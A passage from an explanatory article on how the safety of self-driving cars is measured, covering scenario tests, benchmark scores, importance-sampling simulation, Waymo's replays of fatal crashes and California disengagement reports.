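The calculation for miles driven without a crash also works for test cases. If a system passes *n* randomly drawn cases, the 95% upper bound on the share of such cases it would fail is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The upper bound is 8% for Autoware's 36 cut-ins and 45% for each of the Tesla's two situations, which had five cases each. These figures are rough, because Liu and colleagues spread their cases across the levels of difficulty instead of drawing them purely at random.

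Running each case three times helps less than tripling the number of cases. If all 108 cut-in runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate per run would be 2.7%. But a car that gets through a case once will probably get through it again, so the repeats add little new information.

An 8% failure rate in the test can't be turned into a crash rate without knowing how often the situation occurs on the road. Suppose a car meets a cut-in as difficult as those in the test once every 10,000 miles and crashes in 8% of them. It would have eight crashes per million miles from cut-ins alone, twice the rate of police-reportable crashes from all causes for human drivers. If it met such a cut-in only once every million miles, the same failure rate would add just 0.08 crashes per million miles.

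Small tests can easily miss a real weakness. Autoware crashed in seven of 273 runs when turning left across traffic. A system that crashed that often would have a 46% chance of completing a test of ten cases, run three times each, without a crash, even if the runs were independent.

### Crash types and ways to crash

Liu and colleagues chose 14 situations that match the main types of crash in local records: head-on, angle, rear-end and sideswipe crashes between vehicles, and crashes with pedestrians. These types made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. Liu and colleagues call this "reasonable coverage" but acknowledge that the situations may not represent all city driving.

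The 63.3% figure is based on types of crash, so it does not measure the share of ways to crash that the test covers. A rear-end crash can happen because the car in front stops for a dog, because its brake lights are broken or because the sun is low. A test in which one car follows another in good light matches the type of crash but includes none of these causes. The percentage would also be the same if the test had one case of each type instead of dozens.

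The 14 situations come from records of human crashes. None involves a stopped school bus, a coned-off lane, a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic, the situations behind Waymo's recent recalls. People seldom crash in these situations, so a list based on human crashes would probably leave them out.

### Why no list covers every combination

Testers can add more situations to the list, but they can't cover every combination of conditions. Suppose ten features describe a cut-in, such as the weather, the light, the road surface and the kind of vehicle, and each has five possible values. That gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different cut-ins. Testing them all at one a minute would take more than 18 years. Distances and speeds also vary continuously, so the number of possible cut-ins has no limit.

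Testers measure coverage by category. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews the measures in use and cites a proposal that a measure should be a percentage that testers can realistically bring to 100%. The number of failures found doesn't meet this standard, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

A coverage measure that can reach 100% may do so after too few tests. De Gelder and colleagues describe one that considers each feature separately. In the example with ten features, five well-chosen tests would reach 100% by including every value of every feature once, but would leave 9.8 million combinations untested. A system might handle rain, darkness and a motorcycle separately and still fail to detect a motorcycle on a rainy night.

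A coverage score depends on the categories used as well as the tests. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, extracted over 200,000 situations from drone videos of German motorways. They sorted these into ten categories and labelled them with 18 tags, such as the position of nearby vehicles. Each category had at least ten examples of every tag, so coverage by tag was 100%. Yet about a quarter of the recorded driving time fitted none of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise coverage by driving time to 100% as well, without any new recordings.

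Testers must also decide how extreme the cases they include should be. A UN regulation requires automated systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. One method that de Gelder and colleagues review counts a feature's value as foreseeable if it lies in the range that contains 99% of the distribution. If testers applied this method separately to ten independent features, about 10% of real situations would fall outside the range on at least one of them.

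ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard for limited-access highways, starts from risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Engineers look for these factors in traffic, in what sensors can perceive and in how the vehicle handles, then use them to build a catalogue of critical scenarios. The catalogue depends little on how any one system works, so a regulator can use it for several developers. For the same reason, it leaves out weaknesses specific to one system, such as the limits of its machine learning, which other standards cover. Waymo's school-bus fault was such a weakness, and studying traffic would not have revealed it.

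### Tuning to known tests

A developer that knows the 36 cut-ins can adjust its software until it passes them. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers repair the failures they know about. The repaired software then passes those cases whether or not it has improved at others.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) measured how much testing on familiar situations can overstate a system's ability. They used CARLA, a driving simulator in which researchers often train and test systems on the same kinds of situation. They built 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair had the same location and traffic but differed in one way, such as having an animal in place of a pedestrian. For seven systems that had learned to drive from examples, success rates were on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. One system's rate fell from 85% to 58% even though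 it received the exact position of every object. The rate for a rule-based system that the researchers had extended to handle the changes fell only from 97% to 95%, so the changed routes could be completed.

In one situation a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest learned systems, including one with lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), went from nearly perfect scores to zero. The CARLA simulator has a small set of objects and situations, and commercial systems train on far more varied data, so their scores might fall less. But an outsider can't assume this without testing those systems on something the developer didn't expect.

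One remedy is to keep the cases secret. Another is to publish the method and draw new cases for each test, which is easy when two numbers define a cut-in. A developer can then prepare only by making the car better at handling cut-ins in general. New numbers won't help if every test uses the same junction and the same dummy, so testers have to vary those too. An annex to ISO 34502 covers constrained random testing, in which testers vary conditions at random within set limits to look for dangers that nobody has listed. Gerstenecker and colleagues instead forbid training on their routes, but they have published the routes and the code, so they depend on other researchers' honesty.

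Keeping the test cases secret doesn't stop a developer from retaking the test until the system passes. A system that fails 5% of cases has a 16% chance of passing all 36 cases in a test. If it takes the test ten times, with new cases each time, it has an 82% chance of passing at least once without any improvement. Testers should therefore publish the result of every attempt.

### Scoring a path and letting the system drive

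Academic researchers have the same problem with benchmarks, which are public sets of driving tests with a common score. Many benchmarks are open-loop: the system is given a recorded scene and proposes a path but doesn't drive it. The score traditionally depends on how far this path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, nearly always in a simulator, and its actions change the situations it meets next.

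Suppose a system drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second. In an open-loop test, each scene starts from where the human driver was, in the middle of the lane, so the system's error always looks small. In a closed-loop test, the system would be a metre off course after ten seconds and would soon leave the lane. Open-loop scores can also penalise good driving. If the human passed a parked van on the left and the system would have waited behind it, the system loses marks even though both choices were safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that other road users in open-loop tests usually don't respond to the system.

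Open-loop tests can give good scores to systems that can't see. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) recounts how researchers found this on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded scenes. A simple program with no cameras could compete with full driving systems by using the car's own motion and the navigation command. Many of the scenes were straightforward, so continuing as before was often close to what the human driver did.

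The designers of a newer benchmark, NAVSIM, removed the easiest scenes and changed the scoring. A computer simulates the proposed path for four seconds and calculates

score = *collision* × *road* × (5 × *gap* + 5 × *progress* + 2 × *comfort*) / 12.

Each term runs from 0 to 1. A path that causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road scores zero. The term *gap* measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a collision. The other road users only repeat their recorded movements. A car without cameras that keeps a constant speed scores only 21 out of 100.

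Löwens and colleagues nevertheless found a way to score well without seeing the traffic. They took a camera-based system and replaced its view of each scene with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The system then knew the road layout and how busy the place usually was, but not where the other cars were or whether the light was red. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 for the original system and 94.8 for the human drivers. It drove cautiously, and its starting speed and acceleration often indicated what it should do next. For example, if the car was already slowing near a crosswalk, it only had to keep slowing for four seconds.

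The same trick worked much less well on Bench2Drive, the main closed-loop benchmark, where the system has to keep driving. Bench2Drive has 220 routes in CARLA. They are only about 150 metres long, with one dangerous event each, and some are in towns the systems have seen in training, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

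The benchmark's main score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and running a red light by 0.7. A system that drives four routes perfectly and hits a pedestrian on the fifth averages 90 out of 100. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, and the best scored slightly less than that. An outsider should also ask for the number of collisions.

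### Do benchmark scores predict driving?

Wang and colleagues collected published results for systems that researchers had tested for both path error and closed-loop driving score. Across seven systems, the correlation between the two was −0.36. If smaller path errors reliably went with better driving, the correlation would be strongly negative. One this weak could easily be due to chance, though seven systems are too few to show that there is no relationship. UniAD, a well-known research system, had the smallest path error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

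NAVSIM scores did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The rankings still differed in places. SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving slowly, but the version of the Bench2Drive score they used reports slow driving separately, so the reason is unclear. A high correlation across systems also doesn't mean the NAVSIM score measures what it seems to. Systems that see well may do better on both benchmarks even though, as the memory experiment showed, a system can do well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic.

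NAVSIM's second version also tests systems from artificial viewpoints near the recorded one, to see whether they can recover from small errors. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that this method's results correlate strongly with those of closed-loop simulation. The camera-free system also scored close to its original on this version.

These studies compare one kind of test with another, and none includes public roads. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, came slightly closer to road conditions by including a small remote-controlled car. In simulation, they found that open-loop errors predicted driving performance even less well than earlier studies had reported. Giving more weight to errors in scenes where the system was unsure improved the correlation between errors and driving performance by over 13%, and by more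 on the remote-controlled car.

Tests built from a system's own drives have given more encouraging results. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes replaying two seconds of a real event and then letting the system drive for eight seconds in simulation. Measures such as how well it kept to the centre of the lane correlated highly with the same measures from the road. These are measures of everyday driving, so they don't show that the simulation would predict crashes.

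Closed-loop scores can mislead too. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's standard controller, which turns a planned path into steering, often steered towards the next point on the route instead of following the system's plan. When they prevented this, UniAD's score fell from 53 to 20, while that of a similar system, VAD, stayed at 52. A program that used no sensor data and followed the route at 5 metres a second scored 49. The comparison used only ten routes, so small differences mean little, but much of UniAD's score had clearly come from the controller. The benchmark's comfort score was also misleading, because it mostly measured how long a car stood still.

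Such gaps matter more when developers train a system to get a high score. NAVSIM's original score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of paths that were almost equal on the measures that do count towards the score. One path in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 metres on average, yet the scores differed by only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training one system to maximise the score raised its score from 0.863 to 0.905 but lowered its compliance with the direction of traffic from 0.980 to 0.967. Another system improved on both, so the harm is not inevitable. NAVSIM's second version penalises wrong-way driving, but researchers can add penalties only for gaps that someone has noticed.

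### Ruling systems out

Scenario tests are better at exposing unsafe systems than at certifying safe ones. Passing 36 cut-in tests leaves much about a system's safety unknown, but hitting most of the pedestrians who step into the road is a good reason to keep it off public streets. The tests are also quick. Running each of the 783 Michigan cases three times takes 2,349 runs, or about 39 hours at a minute a run. Track tests take longer to set up, but they need far less time than driving the hundreds of millions of miles required to compare deaths.

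A failure doesn't always show that a system is worse than a human driver. At 11 mph, a car braking at the test's limit of 7.06 m/s² stops in 1.8 metres. But even a driver who expects to brake takes about 0.7 seconds to react, and the car travels 3.5 metres in that time. An attentive person might therefore crash in some of the hardest cases. Testers could run the same cases with a model of an attentive driver, as Waymo does in its collision tests, and treat a system's crash as disqualifying only if the modelled driver avoids crashing in the same case.

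Because the tests are cheap, a regulator or developer can repeat them for every software release, long before there are enough crashes to compare releases. They can also add new situations, such as a stopped school bus or a closed freeway lane, when faults appear on the road. A few dozen runs past a school bus might have exposed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release before the software reached some 3,000 cars, though they wouldn't have shown that the release was safe.

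## Using simulation to reach rare events

Staged tests show how a car handles a dangerous situation, but testers can't turn the results into a crash rate without knowing how often the situation occurs. A simulator can put the car in danger far more often than real traffic would, and testers can then correct for the difference to estimate the crash rate in real traffic.

Without that correction, simulation is almost as slow as driving. If a run ends in a crash with probability μ, the relative error after *N* runs is about 1/√(*N*μ). *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives the example of a one-in-a-million event, whose probability takes 10 billion runs to estimate with a relative error of 1%.

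### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling means testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and weighting the results back to their true frequency. The estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *W*(*x*) × *I*(*x*), with *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

The sum runs over all *n* simulations. *I*(*x*) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. *P*(*x*) is how often the situation *x* occurs in real traffic, and *q*(*x*) is how often the tester simulates it.

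Take a dangerous cut-in that occurs once in 10,000 encounters with other vehicles. The system crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never in any other encounter, so its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one per million encounters. A tester who copied real traffic would need a million runs, on average, to see one crash. Instead, the tester puts the cut-in into half of 1,000 runs:

1. The 500 cut-ins produce about five crashes.
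2. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, because the cut-in is 5,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road.
3. The weighted crashes add up to 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001.
4. Dividing by the 1,000 runs gives 0.000001, or one crash per million encounters.

The other 500 runs have a weight of about 2 each, but they contain no crashes and add nothing to the sum.

An estimate based on five crashes is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.3 per million. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 10,000 crashes, or two million runs, compared with 10 billion runs in a simulation that copied real traffic.

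More runs reduce only the random error. If the tester assumes the cut-in occurs once in 10,000 encounters but it really occurs once in 5,000, every weight is half what it should be, and so is the estimated crash rate, even after a billion runs. The tester therefore still needs good data on real traffic.

### How a precise estimate can be wrong

The weighting is valid only if the simulation includes every situation in which the system might crash. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017), an early use of the method for automated vehicles, includes this condition. A simulation that meets it can still miss some of these situations because they are too rare to occur in the runs.

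Suppose the same system also fails to recognise vans with their rear doors open. It meets such a van once in 100,000 encounters and hits half of them, which adds five crashes per million encounters and brings the true rate to six. The tester doesn't know about the vans and runs 10,000 simulations, half of them with the cut-in. The cut-ins produce about 50 crashes, so the tester reports 1.0 crash per million encounters, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.3, far below the true rate of six.

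The chance that a van causes a crash in the other 5,000 runs is about 2.5%. One such crash would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 201 per million. The method is statistically unbiased because its estimates would average six per million, the true rate, over many repetitions. But the tester would get a sixth of that rate 39 times out of 40, and more than 30 times that rate the other time.

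The tester can catch the crudest mistakes by checking that the weights of all the runs, with and without crashes, average about 1. If the tester simulated only cut-ins, the weights would average 0.0001, showing that 99.99% of real encounters were missing. Leaving out the vans would change the average by only 0.00001, too little for this check to detect.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen even in a very simple case. A single quantity follows a bell curve, and the system fails at both extremes, but the tester samples around only one of them. If failures begin four standard deviations out on one side and three on the other, a tester who samples around the four-deviation point would report about 3 failures in 100,000. The true figure is about 1.4 in 1,000, or 44 times as high. The tester would see a failure on the other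 side only about once in 800 billion runs, so the measured error would usually look small.

Arief and colleagues propose reporting an upper bound on the crash probability instead of a best estimate. A neural network learns from trial runs which conditions lead to a crash, and the method draws a boundary around those conditions wide enough to include every failure. The boundary is guaranteed to include them all only if making a dangerous situation worse never makes it safe again. That assumption is reasonable for braking distances, but software might fail to recognise a van 20 metres away and hit it, yet recognise the same van at 15 metres and avoid it. A simpler precaution is to look for failures in several different ways before choosing what to sample, and to publish how often the simulation included each situation.

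### Teaching traffic to be dangerous

A cut-in takes a few seconds and involves one other car, but on a whole trip, dozens of vehicles make a new choice several times a second. The trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all these choices. If a tester makes each of 100 choices slightly too rare, so that every ratio is 1.1, the weight is about 14,000, and if each is slightly too common, with a ratio of 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003. The estimate can then depend almost entirely on a few trips with very large weights.

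Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), dealt with this by having nearly all the simulated vehicles drive as people do. At selected moments, a neural network makes a chosen vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and only those moments affect the weight that corrects for the higher probability.

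The network has to learn which moments to choose, but almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary traffic, so most of the training data is useless. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments and joined up the rest, which is what "dense" refers to. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps. They then counted the runs needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Runs with natural traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Times faster |
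|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the track tests, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles that existed only in its software.

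On the 400-metre highway, the trained traffic caused about 3,200 crashes per million runs, compared with 0.16 per million in natural traffic. The average crash therefore had a weight of about 0.00005. Without the weights, the system would look 20,000 times as dangerous as it was.

In one version of the training, the network learned from the traffic it was itself producing. That traffic caused more and more crashes, which looked like progress, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate, the same failure that Arief and colleagues describe. Feng and colleagues detected the error because they had also run 234 million simulations with natural traffic. Someone testing a much safer system might not be able to run enough simulations to make that comparison.

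### The Driving Intelligence Test

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan turned this work into the Driving Intelligence Test, which complements their test of 14 staged situations. The car drives laps of a simulated town with three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights, and the other vehicles behave differently on each lap.

Liu and colleagues made simulated drivers crash by giving each one a small chance, at every moment, of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This produced red-light running, careless left turns and bad merges. They kept adjusting how often each kind of error occurred and rerunning the simulation until the mix of crashes was close to that in real records. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data.

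To speed up the test, the program estimates which nearby vehicle could do the most harm. It multiplies the chance that a person would make each manoeuvre by the chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more common.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on cloud servers. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. As in the staged tests, the operating conditions were easy, and Liu and colleagues gave the software the true position of every other vehicle.

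The laps also revealed faults that nobody had deliberately set up. When a car edged into a roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. When Autoware had right of way in a roundabout, it did not react to an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path, which caused several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals. The Autoware manual already listed this limitation.

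These results are strong evidence that this version of Autoware was unfit for public roads. Its simulated crash rate would have to be a thousand times too high for Autoware to be as safe as human drivers. But for a system that crashed twice per million miles in the simulator, a twofold error would be enough to change the conclusion.

### What matching the human crash rate shows

Liu and colleagues tuned the drivers' errors to reproduce the real pattern of crashes, so the agreement between 2.93 and 3.00 mainly shows that the tuning worked. Comparing the simulator with real traffic on things they hadn't tuned would give stronger evidence. They checked that the simulator produced varied speeds, traffic densities and waits at traffic lights, but had no real measurements to compare them with.

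A simulator can also match the real crash rate while getting wrong how often drivers get into conflicts and how often they escape them. Real drivers might get into 100 conflicts per million miles and escape from 97, while simulated drivers get into 10 and escape from 7. Both groups crash three times per million miles. If a self-driving car gets into conflicts as often as the drivers around it and crashes in 1% of them, it will crash once per million miles on the road but only 0.1 times per million miles in the simulator.

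The match doesn't cover sensors, because the simulated people don't have cameras and Autoware didn't use its own. Even when Liu and colleagues put Autoware in a real car on the university's track, they fed it the positions of the virtual traffic directly. They acknowledge this gap and suggest adding software that simulates what sensors would detect. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* instead models the mistakes a perception system makes and simulates the harmful ones more often. This requires a good record of those mistakes, which is least likely to include the rarest ones.

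The simulator also can't produce some unusual human behaviour. In one fatal crash in Arizona, a skateboarder was holding on to the back of a vehicle as it sped up. A model in which drivers sometimes fail to notice nearby vehicles will never generate that behaviour, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

People may also react differently to a driverless car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) stresses that other road users must be able to interpret and predict what automated vehicles do. Autoware overreacted in 81% of the staged cut-ins, for example, and a driver following it might not expect it to brake so hard. The simulated drivers learned from traffic among people, so they respond to the tested car as if a person were driving it. Matching the human crash rate can't show whether real drivers would respond to a driverless car that way.

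The method for choosing dangerous manoeuvres has a related weakness. To estimate which manoeuvres would cause a crash, the program uses a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. If a person could easily cope with a manoeuvre, the program does little to make it more common, even if the tested software can't cope with it. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping some natural behaviour in the simulation, so the situation can still occur, but it may be as rare as the open-doored vans. Autoware failed so often that this hardly mattered, but a much better system's remaining failures might be mostly of this kind.

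### Replaying fatal crashes

A simulation can use reconstructions of real crashes instead of invented traffic. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where their employer, Waymo, already ran its driverless taxis. They obtained usable records for 91 crashes and kept 72, leaving out crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, crashes on roads that Waymo's maps didn't cover, and crashes in which its car couldn't reasonably replace any vehicle, such as a motorcycle hitting a tree.

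An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. The engineers didn't know who would use the results or why, which made it harder for them to favour Waymo, even unconsciously.

The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software from February 2021. They distinguished the initiator, who made the first unexpected move, from the responder, who had to react to it. In a crash between two cars, they could run the simulation once for each role, so the 72 crashes gave 91 cases.

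The researchers chose the Waymo car's starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, because a Waymo car keeps to the speed limit, it would reach a junction later than a speeding driver had and might miss the other car by luck. The simulated road user made no attempt to avoid the crash, even if the real person had. The researchers ran every case five times and kept the worst result, though the five runs hardly differed.

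| Driver replaced | Cases | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The 100% figure is the less informative of the two main results. The human drivers who initiated these crashes had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic. Waymo's software avoided the crashes by driving normally, without any emergency manoeuvres. This is a real benefit because people keep making these mistakes, but a car that obeys signals and stays in its lane would avoid many of the same crashes even if it had serious faults elsewhere.

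The responder cases are harder. Waymo's car avoided all ten pedestrian crashes in this group, most of which involved people crossing where they had no right of way. In the four crashes it made less severe, another driver turned left in front of it at the last moment. The benefit in those four varied widely, with the estimated risk of serious injury falling from 11% to 0.7% in one case but only from 48% to 37% in another. The 82% is also imprecise because it is based on just 39 cases, and the true figure could be anywhere from about two-thirds to about nine-tenths.

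Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) summarises the study as showing that the car avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes, except those in which it was struck from behind. That is accurate, but "mitigated" includes the fall from 48% to 37%. The exception also removes all three unchanged cases, although a car waiting at a red light can do little about the driver behind it.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that police records leave out much of what happened. Most of the simulations contain no surrounding traffic, so no parked lorry or queue of cars hides the approaching vehicle. The simulated sensors also perform at their average level. If a sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a simulation of its average performance will never include the miss. Some of the avoided crashes were close calls that small changes could have turned into collisions.

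### Comparing the software with an attentive driver

The drivers in fatal crashes are a poor standard because almost any replacement would do better. Many of them were drunk, speeding or distracted, and all of them, by definition, failed to avoid the crash.

In a later study, Scanlon and colleagues therefore compared Waymo's software with NIEON, the company's model of a sober driver who is already watching the hazard. They left out the three cases in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 20 of the remaining 36 responder cases, Waymo's software avoided the crash without braking or swerving hard, for example by slowing early. The other 16 required an emergency response.

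| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes could easily be chance. The injury results are somewhat stronger evidence. In all six cases where the model crashed, the software had a lower risk of serious injury, mainly because it reacted sooner. In three of them, the model hadn't begun to brake or swerve before the impact. If the two were equally good, the software would have the lower risk in all six only about 1.6% of the time. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across its path, so they are evidence about only one type of crash.

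The model starts each conflict at the speed the software was driving. In one case that was the speed limit, slightly faster than the real driver had been going, and the model's crash was a little worse than the original. Waymo says its newer model, ReD, doesn't need the hand-marked events that NIEON relies on, so researchers could run it on thousands of cases instead of 16.

SAE International published the comparison in April 2026, but Waymo had released the same results in 2022, so they describe software that is now several years old.

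### Crashes only a machine would cause

Like choosing test situations from crash records, replaying human crashes can show which of those crashes a machine would prevent, but not which new ones it would cause. A system with Waymo's school-bus and closed-lane faults could still have scored 52 out of 52.

The new crashes matter as much as the prevented ones. If *h* is the human rate of fatal crashes, *r* the share that the system prevents and *m* the rate of crashes that only it would cause, its total rate is

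*h* × (1 − *r*) + *m*.

The system is safer than people only if *m* is less than *r* × *h*. If *h* is roughly 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, a system that prevented 90% of human crashes would have to cause fewer than 0.92 deaths over the same distance in crashes of its own. Replays provide evidence about *r* but not about *m*.

Road driving puts an upper bound on *m*, but the bound is not yet low enough. According to the published accounts, Waymo's cars caused no fatal crashes in 271.3 million driverless miles, so the bound is 3/271.3 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles. This is slightly above the 0.92 that would cancel out the benefit, though the true figure may well be close to zero.

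Scanlon and colleagues accept the objection, writing that an automated system may fail in different ways from a person, and that people may misjudge what it is about to do or behave differently around it. They reply that Waymo never relied on replays alone. It also analyses possible hazards and hardware faults, simulates billions of miles of driving, reruns situations from its own logs and introduces its cars gradually, starting with trained people at the wheel.

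This is a good answer to the charge that Waymo has ignored the problem. Simulated driving and replayed logs, unlike old police reports, can reveal mistakes that only the software would make. But they do so only in situations the simulator or the logs contain. The school-bus and closed-lane faults reached public roads despite all these methods. Outsiders also can't see the results of the simulated miles, so they mostly have to take Waymo's account of this work on trust.

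### What an outsider needs in order to trust a simulator

A simulator should be able to find known faults. A developer could load an old software release with a fault that later appeared on the road, such as Waymo's release of August 2025, and check whether the simulator reveals the faulty behaviour at school buses. The developer would have to use a version of the simulator from before anyone knew of the fault, since engineers normally add such cases afterwards. If the simulator misses most known faults, its results are little evidence that the software has no unknown ones.

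The simulated sensors need a separate check. Scanlon and colleagues say that Waymo validated them against recorded data. An outsider would want to see that comparison for average conditions and for the worst ones, such as low sun, heavy rain and pedestrians half hidden by parked cars.

Testers who estimate a crash rate by importance sampling should publish the unweighted number of crashes, the weights and the sources of the real-world frequencies. The estimate is unreliable if one or two runs supply most of it. A second team could repeat the test with a different way of choosing dangerous situations, which might find what the original method missed.

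Access is harder to arrange for the Driving Intelligence Test than for a track test. Liu and colleagues needed no help from Tesla to test one of its cars with dummies on a track. But a real camera can't see the virtual cars in the Driving Intelligence Test, so testers have to feed altered images or object positions into the software. With a commercial system, this requires the developer's cooperation. A regulator could make that cooperation a condition of approval.

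The most convincing way to check a simulator is to compare its predictions with later crashes on the road. Before releasing new software, a developer could file the simulator's crash forecast with a regulator, broken down by type of crash and kind of road. If the forecast was 20 injury crashes over the next 30 million miles and the cars had 25, chance could explain the difference. If they had 40, the forecast would have been too low, and the regulator would have reason to doubt the simulator's forecasts of deaths as well.

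## Using takeovers and near misses in place of crashes

A developer can learn from a system's driving without waiting for crashes. In the year to November 2025, Waymo's test cars drove about 3.35 million miles on California's roads. At the rate IIHS found for Waymo's driverless cars, they would have about four police-reportable crashes over that distance, and a count of four has a random error of about 50%. Over the same miles, Waymo reported 174 disengagements, moments when the system hands over control or a human takes it. A count of 174 has a random error of about 8%.

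Near misses are also more common than crashes, and they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. But it is difficult to infer the risk of crashes from the number of takeovers or near misses.

### What California's disengagement reports counted

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report their disengagements every year. Companies had to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The reports gave the date, place and cause of each disengagement and the miles each car drove each month, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

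Companies had to decide for themselves when safety "required" a takeover. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concludes that the definition was too loose for uniform reporting. Waymo wrote in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that California's term covered only certain safety-relevant disengagements. Yet the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules says the old requirement covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If the DMV and Waymo, with one of the largest test fleets, understood the rule differently, smaller companies probably differed over it too.

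The number of takeovers also depends on the safety driver. Suppose two companies test identical software over the same distance, and each company's drivers have some doubt about the car 100 times. If one company's drivers take over every time and the other's only ten times, the second company drives ten times as far per takeover, even though its testing is more dangerous.

The mix of roads a company tests on distorts its disengagement rate, just as it distorts its crash rate. If a system disengages once every 1,000 miles in the city and once every 20,000 miles on freeways, a company that does 90% of its testing on freeways would average about 6,900 miles per disengagement, while one that does 90% in the city would average about 1,100. A company that looks for difficult junctions reports worse figures, even though it learns more about its software.

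### Comparing Waymo, Zoox and Nuro

Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives California DMV figures for three companies, including two years of data for Nuro.

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
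| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars went three times as far per disengagement as Waymo's. Chance can't explain this, since the 95% interval is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles for Zoox and 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo. But Zoox may have tested on easier roads, told its drivers to wait longer before taking over, or counted fewer of their takeovers as disengagements. The reports gave the kind of road for each disengagement but not the miles driven on each kind, so outsiders couldn't correct for differences in roads. They also covered only driving under testing permits, which left out Waymo's commercial taxi service. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that the DMV did not intend the reports to be used to compare companies.

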